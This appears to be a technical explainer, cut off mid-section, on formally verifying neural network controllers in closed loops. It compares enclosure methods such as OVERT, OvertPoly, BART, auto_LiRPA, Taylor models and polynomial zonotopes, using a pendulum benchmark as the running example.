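# Choosing a neural network verifier for closed-loop control verification: speed, precision and scalability

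## What is being verified when a neural network controls a machine?

Closed-loop verification of a neural network controller means proving mathematically that a machine controlled by a neural network will meet its specification from every starting condition in a stated range. The machine may be a car keeping its distance, a drone holding its height or a spacecraft approaching another. Engineers train networks for these jobs when a hand-written control law would be hard to find or too large to store. But the trained network is a large nonlinear function without readable rules, so nobody can tell by inspection what it will output for an untested input.

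A proof usually uses two tools. A network verifier proves facts about the network's outputs for every input in a given set, and a second tool computes bounds that contain every possible motion of the machine. Users can often swap the network verifier for another, and the choice affects how long the proof takes, how tight its result is and how large a system it can cover.

### The closed loop, with a pendulum as the example

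Control engineers call the physical system the plant and describe it by its equations of motion, the dynamics. The controller, here always a feedforward neural network, maps the measured state of the plant to a control input such as a torque. Controller and plant together form the closed loop: the control input changes the state, and the new state determines the next control input. In discrete time, with k counting the steps,

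x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)), where u(k) = N(x(k)).

Here x is the state, u the control input, f the dynamics and N the network. Running the system means repeatedly applying the map f(x, N(x)).

Under sample-and-hold control, a digital controller samples the plant's state once per fixed control period and holds the plant's input constant until the next sample. The state changes continuously between samples.

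A small example comes from ARCH-COMP, a yearly "friendly competition" in which developers run their verification tools on shared problems. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a single pendulum: a ball of mass m on a massless rod of length L, with a motor that applies a torque T. If θ is the angle from upright, in radians, and c a friction coefficient, then

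θ″ = (g/L) sin θ + (T − c θ′) / (mL²).

The benchmark sets m = L = 0.5, g = 1 and c = 0, which reduces the equation to θ″ = 2 sin θ + 8T. Gravity pulls the ball away from upright and the torque has to push it back. The state is the angle θ together with the angular velocity ω = θ′, and the control period is 0.05 seconds. For tools that work in discrete time, the competition uses forward Euler integration, which multiplies the current rate of change by the time step:

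θ(k+1) = θ(k) + 0.05 ω(k)

ω(k+1) = ω(k) + 0.1 sin θ(k) + 0.4 u(k)

The initial set is a box, meaning one interval for each variable, with θ between 1 and 1.175 and ω between 0 and 0.2. The pendulum starts 57 to 67 degrees from upright and may already be falling. The specification requires θ to stay between 0 and 1 from 0.5 to 1 second, or at steps 10 to 20 in discrete time. The controller therefore has half a second to bring the pendulum within 1 radian of upright, and must then keep it there without tipping it past upright.

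Most specifications are built from reach and avoid requirements. Reach means that every run arrives in a goal set, and avoid means that no run enters an unsafe set. The competition's navigation problem combines the two by requiring a robot to stay clear of an obstacle for six seconds and be in the goal region at the end.

The sampling is also part of the verification problem. immrax, one of the competing tools, can only analyse a network that acts continuously, and under continuous control the pendulum does not meet its specification. Three other tools prove the specification for the same network under sample-and-hold control.

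### The network

A feedforward network passes a vector of numbers through a series of layers. In the notation of Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, a layer computes z = Wx + b, with a matrix of weights W and a vector of biases b, and then applies an activation function σ to each entry of z. The last layer normally leaves the activation out. Three activations recur in control:

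- ReLU: max(0, z), which is zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones unchanged;
- sigmoid: 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a smooth S-curve between 0 and 1;
- tanh: a similar S-curve between −1 and 1.

ReLU has two linear pieces, so a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Fixing which neurons have positive inputs reduces the whole network to one affine function. Sigmoid and tanh are curved, so a method that enumerates linear pieces cannot treat them exactly.

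The pendulum's controller has two inputs (θ and ω), two hidden layers of 25 ReLU neurons each, and one output, the torque, according to JuliaReach's *Inverted Pendulum*, a worked example from the makers of another competing tool. Even in a network this small, the 50 neurons allow 2^50 on-off patterns, about a million billion, but only a small fraction of them can occur because the network has just two inputs.

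### Why tests do not settle the question

Much research on network verification analyses the network alone. A common test case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues turn advisories. An early prototype replaced a very large lookup table with 45 small ReLU networks, and researchers have proved many properties of them. A typical property is that the network advises a turn if another aircraft, the intruder, is directly ahead and approaching. Such a property is open-loop because it concerns a single evaluation of the network.

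*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) instead checks whether the aircraft come too close. It makes generous assumptions (perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed) and still finds near mid-air collisions. In one, the system commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but its own aircraft is too slow to get clear. No single advisory is at fault, so checking advisories one at a time would probably not have exposed the problem. In another, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the advisories steer it back in. Open-loop checks can also fail a safe system, because the network may violate a property only at states that the closed loop never reaches.

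Simulation exercises the whole loop, and one unsafe run is enough to refute safety, but no number of safe runs can prove that the untested starting states in between are safe. Bak and Tran measured how much random simulation can miss on the system they had just shown to be unsafe. They ran a hundred batches of 1.5 million random encounters for each of two settings. With both aircraft at the same altitude, there were about 17 collisions per batch on average. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, the average fell to 0.07, so at least 93 of the hundred batches had no collisions. Their own search, which works backwards from the collisions, usually produced a counterexample in under a minute. Uniform random sampling is a weak form of testing, and a guided search would do better, but it would not prove safety if it found no collisions.

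A simulated run that violates the specification may not prove a real violation, because simulation uses rounded arithmetic and approximate integration. The competition tool CORA therefore repeats the run with a rigorous set-based analysis before it reports a violation.

### Reachable sets and verdicts

A proof has to cover all starting states at once. The reachable set R(k) contains every state the closed loop can be in at step k. R(0) is the initial set, and R(k+1) consists of f(x, N(x)) for all x in R(k). An avoid specification holds at step k if R(k) and the unsafe set share no state. For a reach specification, it is enough that R(k) lies inside the goal set.

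The exact reachable set is usually too complicated to compute, because every pass through the network and the dynamics bends it further. Tools instead compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains R(k) and probably some states the system never visits. If this larger set does not overlap the unsafe region, neither does the exact set. A method is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and over-approximation is the usual way to achieve soundness.

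A method is complete for a class of problems if it always ends with a proof or a true counterexample. No method is complete for closed loops over unlimited time. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves this using a plant whose next state is simply the network's output. The proof constructs ReLU networks with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. Each evaluation of the network carries out one instruction of a two-counter machine, a minimal computer that can run any program, and the state stores the current line number and the two counters. Deciding whether the loop ever reaches the target set then amounts to deciding whether the program ever halts, which no algorithm can do for all programs.

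The question is easier over a fixed number of steps. If the plant is also piecewise linear, the unrolled loop is a finite problem that a complete network verifier can solve in principle. This may still take too long, because checking a single evaluation of a ReLU network is already NP-complete, and every known algorithm for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case. If the plant's dynamics are curved, the problem is undecidable again. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) gives this as the reason for seeking a sound approximation, as tight as possible, instead of an exact answer.

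A complete verifier is complete only for the problem it is given. To use one on the pendulum, we must first replace the sine with piecewise linear bounds that contain it. The verifier then solves this altered problem, and a counterexample to it may not correspond to any real motion of the pendulum. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) calls this a spurious counterexample. Bak and Tran's completeness theorem has a similar limitation. With enough refinement, their method either finds a collision in the original system or proves that a modified version, which rounds the state before each network evaluation, is safe. A proof for the rounded version does not carry over to the original.

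Closed-loop tools therefore return one of three verdicts: verified, falsified or unknown. Unknown means that the over-approximation touched the unsafe set, or left the goal set, but the tool found no real run that does so. The states that violate the specification may all be ones the system never reaches. On one double-pendulum problem in the 2026 competition, CORA returned unknown, while CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both proved the specification after splitting the initial set into smaller boxes.

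### Where the error enters

An over-approximation can grow too large at three places.

**Bounding the network.** A network that computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x) for x between −1 and 1 outputs the absolute value of x, which lies between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic, the bounding method that requires the least computation, gives each of the two neurons the range 0 to 1 and adds the ranges to get 0 to 2. This range is sound but twice as wide as necessary, because the method does not account for the fact that the two neurons are never positive together.

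**Enclosing the dynamics.** A straight line through the end points of the sine curve between 1 and 1.175 runs at most about 0.0034 below the curve. This gap grows roughly with the square of the interval's width, so when loose network bounds widen the range of angles at later steps, the enclosure of the sine also becomes looser.

An analysis can greatly overestimate the range of reachable states if it ignores the dependence between variables. Suppose x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), the controller outputs exactly u = −0.5x, and x starts between −1 and 1. The true state halves at every step and is within 0.001 of zero after ten steps. Now suppose the analysis keeps only the two ranges, x in [−1, 1] and u in [−0.5, 0.5], and assumes any value of one can occur with any value of the other. The computed range then grows by half at every step and reaches about ±58 after ten, even though the controller bounds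 and the plant model are exact.

The same loss occurs from one step to the next. If the dynamics turn a square by 45 degrees per step and the analysis encloses the result in an upright box each time, every enclosure lengthens the sides by a factor of √2. After eight steps the real square is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide. This growth is called the wrapping effect. Sidrane and colleagues call a step concrete if it starts afresh from a box, and symbolic if it keeps the dependence on earlier states. Symbolic steps give much tighter sets, but each one adds constraints for the solver to handle, so long chains of them require a lot of computation.

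### Speed, precision and scalability

Speed means the seconds until a tool returns a verdict. Precision refers to the size of the computed set, and the smaller of two sound over-approximations is the more precise. A proof needs more precision when the specification leaves less slack, and the pendulum specification leaves little. JuliaReach proves it for starting angles up to 1.175 radians, but a start at θ = 1.2 and ω = 0.2 violates it, so the largest angle for which it holds lies within a gap of 0.025 radians. Even the successful proof splits the initial set into 12 boxes.

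Scalability describes how time and looseness grow with the size of the network, the number of state variables and the horizon. The number of control steps in the horizon matters more than its length in seconds. The pendulum needs 20 evaluations of its network. A cart-pole problem in the same competition needs 500, because it runs for 10 seconds with a control period of 0.02 seconds, and most of the tools fail on it. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) point out in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* that faster sampling normally improves control but shrinks the region that existing methods can prove safe, because every extra step adds error. The networks in the 2026 competition are modest, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, so difficulty at this scale often comes from the repeated interaction of network and plant.

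Everett describes a trade-off between computation time and looseness in the analysis of a single network. This trade-off is harder to assess in a closed loop. A verifier that bounds the network in milliseconds may be so loose that the user has to split the initial set into hundreds of boxes and analyze each one separately, while a slower, tighter verifier may need only one run.

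## How can nonlinear dynamics be put into a form a verifier can use?

Most network verifiers work with weighted sums and a short list of activation functions. The pendulum's equations also contain sin θ, and a simple car model contains products such as speed times the cosine of the heading. A closed-loop tool replaces such terms with an enclosure, a simpler set or pair of bounding functions guaranteed to contain the true dynamics. The enclosure may be piecewise linear bounds, a single pair of linear bounds, a polynomial with an error interval, or a box, and its form determines which network verifiers can use it.

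An enclosure holds only over a stated range of inputs. To enclose sin θ at step 7, the tool first needs a rough range for θ at that step. It usually gets such ranges from a fast pass of concrete steps.

### One variable at a time: OVERT

OVERT, the method of Sidrane and colleagues, breaks every expression down into additions, subtractions and functions of one variable. Their example is sin(x² + y − log z), with x, y and z each between 1 and 2. OVERT gives each intermediate result its own variable:

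v1 = x², v2 = v1 + y, v3 = log z, v4 = v2 − v3, v5 = sin v4.

The equations for v2 and v4 are already linear, so they stay exact. OVERT replaces each of the other three with a pair of inequalities. For example, v5 must lie between piecewise linear lower and upper bounds on sin v4. The ranges of the variables follow from the inputs. Since x² lies between 1 and 4 and log z between 0 and 0.69, v4 lies between 1.31 and 6, and the sine needs bounds over that whole interval.

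Multiplication takes two variables, so OVERT rewrites a product as xy = exp(log x + log y). This identity holds only for positive factors, so OVERT first shifts and rescales each factor to lie between ξ and 1 + ξ, where ξ is a small positive number. Each product therefore adds two logarithms and an exponential to the functions that must be bounded.

OVERT bounds a one-variable function by splitting its input range into intervals where the curve is either concave (bends downwards) or convex (bends upwards). On a concave interval, a chord (the line segment joining two points on the curve) lies below the curve and a tangent lies above it. On a convex interval, the positions are reversed.

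Between 0 and π/2 the sine is concave. A single chord from (0, 0) to (π/2, 1) is the line 2x/π, which falls short of the curve by up to 0.21, at about x = 0.88. The pendulum's update multiplies the sine by 0.1, so this gap alone could put the computed lower bound on the angular velocity 0.021 too low after one step. More chords follow the curve more closely:

| Chords below sin x on [0, π/2] | Breakpoints | Largest gap | Area between chords and curve |
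|---|---|---|---|
| One | none | 0.21 | 0.215 |
| Two of equal width | 0.785 | 0.070 | 0.052 |
| Two with OVERT's breakpoint | 0.881 | 0.056 | 0.049 |
| Four of equal width | 0.393, 0.785, 1.178 | 0.019 | 0.013 |

OVERT places the breakpoints to minimise the area between the bound and the curve. For chords, the slope of the curve at each breakpoint must then equal the slope of the line joining the two neighbouring breakpoints. For sin x on [0, π/2] with a single breakpoint, the neighbours are the two ends of the interval, so cos x = 2/π and x = 0.881. This is also where the single chord was furthest from the curve. Careful placement helps less than adding a piece. Going from one chord to two of equal width cuts both the largest gap and the area by roughly two thirds or more, while moving the breakpoint from the midpoint to 0.881 cuts the remaining gap by about a fifth and the remaining area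 by 5%.

A tangent segment fits best when it touches the curve at its midpoint. In OVERT, however, the outermost segments must touch the curve at the ends of the stretch, so that the bound stays continuous where the curve starts to bend the other way. With two segments, the upper bound on the sine therefore consists of the lines y = x and y = 1. They meet at x = 1, 0.16 above the curve, which makes the upper bound almost three times as loose as the lower one.

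A numerical solver finds the breakpoints. A slightly misplaced chord breakpoint makes the bound looser but still sound, because every chord of a concave curve lies below the curve. OVERT also moves every bound outward by a small margin to absorb rounding errors. In the pendulum example of Sidrane and colleagues, this margin is 0.01, about three times the largest gap between the curve and a single chord over the range from 1 to 1.175, where the competition's pendulum starts. A tight analysis there would need a smaller margin.

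The last step writes each bound as one formula. For the two chords with a breakpoint at 0.881, where the sine is 0.771, the lower bound is

g(x) = 0.771 · max(0, min(x/0.881, (1.571 − x)/0.690)) + max(0, (x − 0.881)/0.690).

The first term is a tent that reaches 0.771 at the breakpoint and falls to zero at both ends. The second term is zero up to the breakpoint and then rises to 1 at π/2. Their sum is the two chords. Since max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b), and min has a similar form, the bound is a small ReLU network.

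ReLU verifiers can take OVERT's output because it is piecewise linear. If the controller is also piecewise linear, the controller and plant form one piecewise linear problem. Sidrane and colleagues first tried Reluplex, an early ReLU verifier, then moved to a mixed-integer solver, which was faster.

Each extra chord makes this problem harder. A value v satisfies the two-chord lower bound if it lies above the first chord or above the second, so the solver has to consider alternatives. The upper bound creates no alternatives, because v must lie below both tangents, which gives two linear constraints. For a function that bends upwards, the upper bound creates the alternatives instead.

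### Several variables at once: polyhedral enclosures

OVERT keeps all its intermediate variables in the final problem, which preserves precision but leaves the solver with many constraints. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) introduces an alternative tool, OvertPoly, which starts from the same one-variable bounds but merges them into a single enclosure of the whole expression.

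OvertPoly builds the enclosure on a grid over the variables, with a lower value L(p) and an upper value U(p) at each grid point p. With two variables, it cuts each grid rectangle into two triangles. Over each triangle, it places one flat surface through the three lower values and another through the three upper values. With more variables, it uses simplices (the higher-dimensional counterparts of triangles) instead.

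The triangulation follows Delaunay's rule that no grid point lies inside the circle through a triangle's corners. Cutting a rectangle along either diagonal satisfies this rule, so a grid has several valid triangulations. The definition of an enclosure therefore requires the true function to lie between the two surfaces for every valid triangulation.

OvertPoly builds the enclosure of a larger expression from the enclosures of its parts. To combine f and g, it puts both on a common grid and fills in missing values by interpolation. For a sum, it adds the lower values and the upper values at each grid point. For a difference, it subtracts the upper values of g from the lower values of f, and the lower values of g from the upper values of f.

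OvertPoly uses a cruder rule for products. Within each cell of the grid, it takes the lowest and highest value of each factor and multiplies the two intervals. Each grid point then gets the weakest lower and upper bounds among the cells that meet there. For xy on the unit square with a single cell, this gives a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1 everywhere, although the true value at the centre is 0.25. A finer grid narrows the gap between the bounds, but only in proportion to the width of the cells.

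The McCormick inequalities do better. For x between a and b and y between c and d, they are

xy ≥ ay + cx − ac and xy ≥ by + dx − bd,

xy ≤ ay + dx − ad and xy ≤ by + cx − bc.

Each bound on xy comes from multiplying two differences that cannot be negative. The first, for example, is (x − a)(y − c) ≥ 0 expanded. At the centre of the unit square, the bounds place xy between 0 and 0.5. The gap between them is proportional to the cell's area, so halving the cell's width and height cuts the gap to a quarter.

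Akinwande and colleagues measured the effect of the McCormick inequalities on Unicycle, a car model from the ARCH-COMP competition. The car's state is its two position coordinates, heading θ and speed v, and the position coordinates change at the rates v cos θ and v sin θ. Over the first five steps, the inequalities reduced the reachable set's volume by 56% and increased the running time from 19.8 to 23.8 seconds.

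The merged enclosure is still less precise than OVERT's separate constraints. Over Unicycle's full 50 steps, OvertPoly took 3,941 seconds and OVERTVerify, the tool built on OVERT, took 16,348, but OvertPoly's final set was about 60% larger in volume. The gap in precision was much wider on a model of a rotating rigid body, where the products involve a six-dimensional state space. After 20 symbolic steps, OvertPoly's sets were several orders of magnitude larger, though OVERTVerify had already run for more than three hours by the third step.

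The grid also grows exponentially with the number of variables. With five points per axis, three variables need 125 grid points and six need 15,625, before any triangulation.

A mixed-integer solver can use a polyhedral enclosure directly by choosing which simplex contains the current state. OvertPoly encodes the controller in the same mixed-integer program and accepts only ReLU networks. A verifier that computes linear bounds cannot use the enclosure in this form because it needs one affine lower bound and one affine upper bound over a whole box.

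### One affine pair: BART

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, convert a polyhedral enclosure into such a pair with a technique they call BART (Bounding-set Affine Relaxation Technique). The lower bound has the form a_L · x + b_L and the upper bound the form a_U · x + b_U. The slopes a_L and a_U can take any value. The offsets then follow from the values on the grid:

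b_L = the smallest value of L(p) − a_L · p over all grid points p,

b_U = the largest value of U(p) − a_U · p over all grid points p.

In geometric terms, BART tilts a plane to the chosen slope and slides it up until it touches the lowest-lying grid values from below.

The proof of soundness starts at the grid points, where the choice of b_L guarantees that the plane is no higher than L(p). Any other point x lies in some simplex and is a weighted average of its corners, with non-negative weights that add up to one. The enclosure's lower surface at x is the same weighted average of the values of L at those corners. Because the plane is affine, its height at x is also that weighted average of its heights at the corners. The plane therefore lies on or below the surface, which lies below the true function. The same argument with the inequalities reversed proves the upper bound. The proof holds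 for any slope, so a badly chosen slope can loosen the bound but cannot make it unsound.

For the sine on [0, π/2], the conversion loses the precision gained by using two chords. The two-chord lower bound L has the values 0, 0.771 and 1 at p = 0, 0.881 and π/2. With slope a_L = 2/π, the differences L(p) − a_L · p are 0, 0.21 and 0. The smallest is 0, so BART returns the single chord, which lies up to 0.21 below the sine. No other slope does better, because a line that stays below L at both endpoints cannot rise above that chord between them.

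The slope matters more for the upper bound. A slope of 1 gives the line y = x, which is tight for small angles, and a slope of 0 gives y = 1, which is tight near π/2. Which is better depends on the quantity the verifier is bounding. BART leaves the slopes free so that the tool can adjust them by gradient steps, as linear-bound verifiers already do for their ReLU bounds.

Splitting the range recovers the lost precision. If the tool cuts the interval at 0.881 and relaxes each part separately, the lower bound has only one straight piece in each part, and BART reproduces it exactly. A split never loosens the bound at a fixed slope, because the smallest value over fewer grid points cannot be lower. The alternatives that OVERT writes into the constraints become separate subproblems, which CLIPPER, the tool built on BART, searches through.

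Any verifier based on linear bounds can treat the resulting pair as one more operation with known bounds. CLIPPER passes the pair to auto_LiRPA, a library that computes linear bounds for networks. CLIPPER does not restrict the controller's activation function, so it can also handle the sigmoid and tanh controllers that OvertPoly rejects.

### Relaxing each operation separately

auto_LiRPA can also bound the dynamics without a prepared enclosure. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how the library, which supplies the bounds for the verifier α,β-CROWN, does this. It represents the whole function as a computation graph, in which each node is one elementary operation and the edges carry results from one operation to the next. Every node gets an affine lower and upper bound of its own:

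- Weighted sums are already affine, so their bounds are exact.
- For a sine whose argument stays between 0 and π, the lower bound is the chord and the upper bound is a tangent. Between −π and 0 the chord is on top. If the range includes both positive and negative angles, both bounds are tangents.
- For a product, the library uses the McCormick inequalities. It can pick one of the two lower bounds or any weighted average of them, and likewise for the upper bounds.

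The library then works back from the output, replacing each operation with its lower or upper bound according to the sign of its coefficient, until only the inputs remain.

Users can write the plant as ordinary code in PyTorch, a common machine-learning framework. The supported operations include division, powers, exponentials, logarithms, square roots and the usual trigonometric functions, which cover most equations from classical mechanics. The input set must be a box.

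For the sine between 0 and π/2, the lower affine bound is as loose as a single chord, and an upper bound tangent at the midpoint is 0.26 too high at π/2. Each node's bounds also depend on the range of its inputs. According to Li and colleagues, the tightest way to find that range is to repeat the backward computation for the part of the graph that ends at that node, so a plant with many operations needs many such passes.

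Akinwande and colleagues compared this approach with BART on the Unicycle. BART enclosed each product, v cos θ and v sin θ, as a whole. Two alternatives relaxed the trigonometric function and the multiplication separately, one with OVERT's bounds for the individual functions and the other with auto_LiRPA's. All three optimised their slopes for 50 gradient steps, and none split the problem.

| Relaxation | Volume of the set at step 15 | Time |
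|---|---|---|
| BART on the whole product | 4.07 × 10⁻⁶ | 12.4 s |
| Separate operations, OVERT bounds | 1.23 × 10⁻⁶ | 88.3 s |
| Separate operations, auto_LiRPA bounds | 1.21 × 10⁻⁶ | 88.0 s |

The separate relaxations gave sets about 3.3 times smaller by volume but took seven times as long. Volume multiplies the errors of all four state variables, so if the difference is spread evenly among them, each side of the larger set is only about 35% longer. The two slower methods agree to within 2%. This suggests that BART loses precision by enclosing the product as a whole, and that the choice of bounds for sine and cosine hardly matters here.

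The experiment covers one system at one time step, and it gives each method the same number of gradient steps instead of the same amount of time. BART is 76 seconds faster, and a tool could use that time for splitting, which also shrinks the set. It is not known whether the resulting set would be smaller than those from the slower methods.

### Taylor models

Reachability tools from control engineering often use curved enclosures. A Taylor model consists of a polynomial p and an error interval I such that f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in the range. For the sine on [0, π/2], let h = x − π/4. The cubic Taylor polynomial is

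0.707 · (1 + h − h²/2 − h³/6),

and the true sine exceeds it by between 0 and 0.016. The lower and upper bounds together are therefore only 0.016 apart over the whole range, without any breakpoints. OVERT's two-segment bounds are more than ten times as far apart where they are loosest.

Taylor models are also easy to combine. To multiply two of them, a tool multiplies their polynomials and moves every term above a chosen degree into the error interval. The polynomial expresses the current state in terms of the initial one, which preserves much of the dependence between variables from step to step. However, the error interval tends to grow and can dominate the result after many steps.

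Taylor models can also enclose motion in continuous time. OVERT, OvertPoly and CLIPPER analyse a discrete-time map, usually a forward Euler step, and their guarantees do not cover the error of that approximation. Flow*, a reachability tool based on Taylor models, works on the differential equation itself. For each integration step, it finds a set that provably contains the whole motion during that step (a Picard enclosure) and adds the remaining integration error to the Taylor model's interval. Akinwande and colleagues had to remove these calculations to compare the tools on discrete-time systems.

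ReLU verifiers and linear-bound verifiers cannot process a polynomial set directly. CROWN-Reach, one of the competition tools, therefore propagates the plant as a Taylor model with Flow* and analyses the controller with a linear-bound verifier. The verifier requires a box as its input set, so the tool has to find the range of the polynomial for each state variable before every evaluation of the network. Almost any network verifier could analyse the controller, including one for sigmoid or tanh networks, because it never handles the plant's equations.

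### Inclusion functions and mixed-monotone embeddings

An inclusion function takes a box of inputs and returns a box guaranteed to contain all outputs. Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to build one. For many physical systems, monotonicity gives tighter boxes with almost no extra computation. If a function increases with one variable and decreases with another, its minimum over a box lies at the corner where the first variable is smallest and the second is largest. For example, the minimum of x − y is the lower end of x minus the upper end of y.

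A mixed-monotone embedding generalises the idea. It uses a function d with two arguments that increases in the first, decreases in the second and satisfies d(x, x) = f(x). For every x between a lower corner l and an upper corner u, it follows that

d(l, u) ≤ f(x) ≤ d(u, l).

The tool can now treat the two corners as the state of a system with twice as many variables, and a single run of this larger system encloses every run of the original.

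For the pendulum, the embedding is very simple as long as θ stays between −π/2 and π/2, where the sine increases. The next angular velocity then increases with ω, θ and u, so the lower corner becomes

ω_low(k+1) = ω_low(k) + 0.1 sin θ_low(k) + 0.4 u_low(k),

and the upper corner follows the same equation with the upper values. The tool evaluates the sine itself at the two ends, so there is no gap from chords or tangents.

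However, the boxes lose the dependence between angle and torque. A controller that holds the pendulum upright normally applies its lowest torque at the largest angle, but a box's lower corner combines that torque with the smallest angle. The boxes also do nothing to reduce the wrapping effect.

An embedding of this kind works with any network verifier that can turn a box of states into an interval for each control input. immrax, which uses mixed-monotone embeddings, gets these intervals from CROWN, a method based on linear bounds. immrax needs small boxes to give useful results. For the competition's navigation problem, Akinwande and colleagues ran it with its documented setting, which divides the robot's starting positions into a 15 × 15 grid and so requires analysing 225 boxes instead of one.

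## Should the verifier stay separate from the dynamics or share one representation with them?

Sidrane and Kochenderfer presented OVERT at a workshop in 2019, two years before the full paper. They wrote that it "may be implemented with any neural network verification tool", which would let users pick the tool that suits their problem. The claim holds only under certain conditions on the dynamics and the verifier.

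### What the 2019 claim requires

In the full paper, Sidrane and colleagues name Reluplex, MIPVerify and ReluVal as verifiers that can handle curved dynamics only after OVERT's conversion. But after the Reluplex prototype, they used only a mixed-integer program, which they modelled on MIPVerify's encoding and solved with Gurobi, a commercial optimiser.

Later descriptions of the tool are narrower than the 2019 claim. Stanford University lists it as a combination of OVERT and MIPVerify for ReLU controllers. Sidrane (2022), in *Neural network verification for nonlinear systems*, describes the contribution as making mixed-integer programming usable for systems with both ReLU networks and smooth nonlinear functions. The optimiser is the part of the released package, SISL's *OVERTVerify.jl*, that users can easily exchange. The package uses the free GLPK by default, but Gurobi tends to perform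 better.

The method from Sidrane and colleagues needs discrete-time dynamics written as linear and piecewise linear relations, each valid over a stated range. If the control input appears inside a curved term, the tool needs a range for that input before the main analysis starts. They suggest taking this range from any quick estimate, such as interval arithmetic. Their mixed-integer encoding also needs bounds on every neuron, which they compute with a separate method based on Lipschitz constants (limits on how fast a function can change). So although one solver handles the whole loop, the design still includes a second, faster network analysis.

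The verifier must support the controller's activation functions, and it must accept relations as well as functions. A network gives one output for each input, whereas OVERT's enclosure of the sine allows v to lie anywhere between a lower bound g_L(θ) and an upper bound g_U(θ). A mixed-integer solver takes such inequalities directly. For a tool that accepts only networks, a user could add an input s that selects a value between the bounds:

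v = min(g_U(θ), g_L(θ) + s), with s between 0 and the largest gap.

As s varies, v takes every value the enclosure allows, and a few ReLUs can express the min. All 20 steps of the pendulum then become one ReLU network containing 20 copies of the controller. This network has 22 inputs, two for the initial state and one for the sine at each step. A verifier that splits its input box would work far better with two inputs than with 22.

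Under OVERT's approach, the verifier analyses the entire loop. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, instead bounded the dynamics and the network's output separately, using open-source verifiers for the network, and combined the results over multiple time steps. As in CROWN-Reach, the verifier never handles the plant's equations, and the precision of the combined result depends on the bounds the verifier returns.

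### What a verifier can return

Everett shows that most questions about a network are versions of one optimisation problem, which is to minimise some function of the output over a set of inputs. For closed-loop analysis, the answers come in four kinds:

- A yes-or-no answer settles one property, such as whether the torque stays below 0.5 for every state in a box. An incomplete verifier may also return "unsure".
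- An output box gives one interval for each control input.
- Linear bounds give two affine functions of the state, with the control input always between them.
- A set describes the possible outputs by a more detailed shape, and some kinds of set also record which inputs lead to which outputs.

Linear bounds and yes-or-no answers are both easy to convert into a box. For linear bounds, the tool evaluates each bound at the corner of the input box where it is most extreme. For a yes-or-no verifier, the tool repeatedly checks whether the output can exceed some threshold, halving the uncertain range each time. If the torque lies between −2 and 2, nine checks locate each end of its range to within 0.01, which makes 18 checks per step and 360 for the pendulum's 20 steps. No tool can convert a box back into linear bounds tighter than the box, because the box does not show which torque belongs to which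 state.

A yes-or-no answer is more useful when the verifier represents the whole control loop, because it can then check the specification directly. Sidrane and colleagues call this a feasibility problem. On their version of the pendulum, solving it took 77 seconds, compared with 99 for computing reachable sets, and it avoids the looseness of enclosing those sets in boxes.

### Why an exact output range can be useless

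The earlier invented example, x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) with u = −0.5x, shows how much a box can lose. A network with two ReLU neurons can serve as its controller:

u = −0.5 · ReLU(x) + 0.5 · ReLU(−x).

For positive x only the first neuron is active, and for negative x only the second. If x lies between −r and r, the next state lies between −0.5r and 0.5r.

Suppose an exact verifier analyses the controller and returns the tightest possible output range, u in [−0.5r, 0.5r]. The plant analysis then adds this interval to [−r, r] and gets [−1.5r, 1.5r], which is three times too wide.

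Interval arithmetic gives each neuron the range 0 to r here, so the weighted sum lies in [−0.5r, 0.5r], the same range the exact verifier finds. Exact verification therefore wastes time if the tool passes on only a box. Everett points out that several closed-loop methods have this weakness, because they assume the controller could output its extreme values at every state.

A box loses less precision if it bounds a better-chosen quantity. Suppose the tool bounds w = u + 0.5x instead of u. An exact verifier returns zero, and since x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + w(k), the plant analysis gets the true range. Interval arithmetic returns [−r, r] for w, which again gives [−1.5r, 1.5r]. The exact verifier's added precision now justifies its running time. The tool must first find a suitable multiple of x, for example by fitting a line to sampled outputs of the controller.

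Boxes cause a similar loss between time steps. The mixed-integer solver of Sidrane and colleagues treats the controller and the enclosed dynamics together, so it keeps the relation between u and x within a single step. They used it to prove that the pendulum's angle stays above −0.2167 radians for 25 steps of 0.1 seconds. Concrete steps alone gave sets too loose to prove this, so they also computed symbolic sets at steps 10, 20 and 25, each from the previous symbolic set. For a controller with 100 neurons, adding the symbolic sets raised the running time from under 4 minutes to just under 12.

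### Polynomial sets for both halves

One way to keep the relation between the controller's output and the plant's state is to describe both with the same kind of set. CORA does this with polynomial zonotopes, which extend zonotopes, a simpler shape.

A zonotope writes each variable as a centre value plus a weighted sum of symbols, where each symbol can take any value between −1 and 1. Variables that share a symbol depend on each other. In the example, the state is x = r·ε₀, with a single symbol ε₀. Weighted sums of such expressions are exact, so only the activation functions need approximation. For an input between −r and r, a ReLU lies in a strip of slope one half, and a new symbol covers the width of the strip:

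ReLU(x) = 0.5x + 0.25r + 0.25r·ε₁

ReLU(−x) = −0.5x + 0.25r + 0.25r·ε₂

The controller's output is then u = −0.5x + 0.125r·(ε₂ − ε₁). Adding x gives 0.5x + 0.125r·(ε₂ − ε₁), which lies between −0.75r and 0.75r. This is still wider than the true range, but the computed set now shrinks. It shrinks because the formula for u keeps x as a variable, so the −0.5x term cancels half of x when the plant adds the two.

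A polynomial zonotope also allows products and powers of the symbols. On the same range, a parabola follows the ReLU more closely than a straight strip:

ReLU(x) = 0.5x + x²/(2r) + r/16, with an error of at most r/16.

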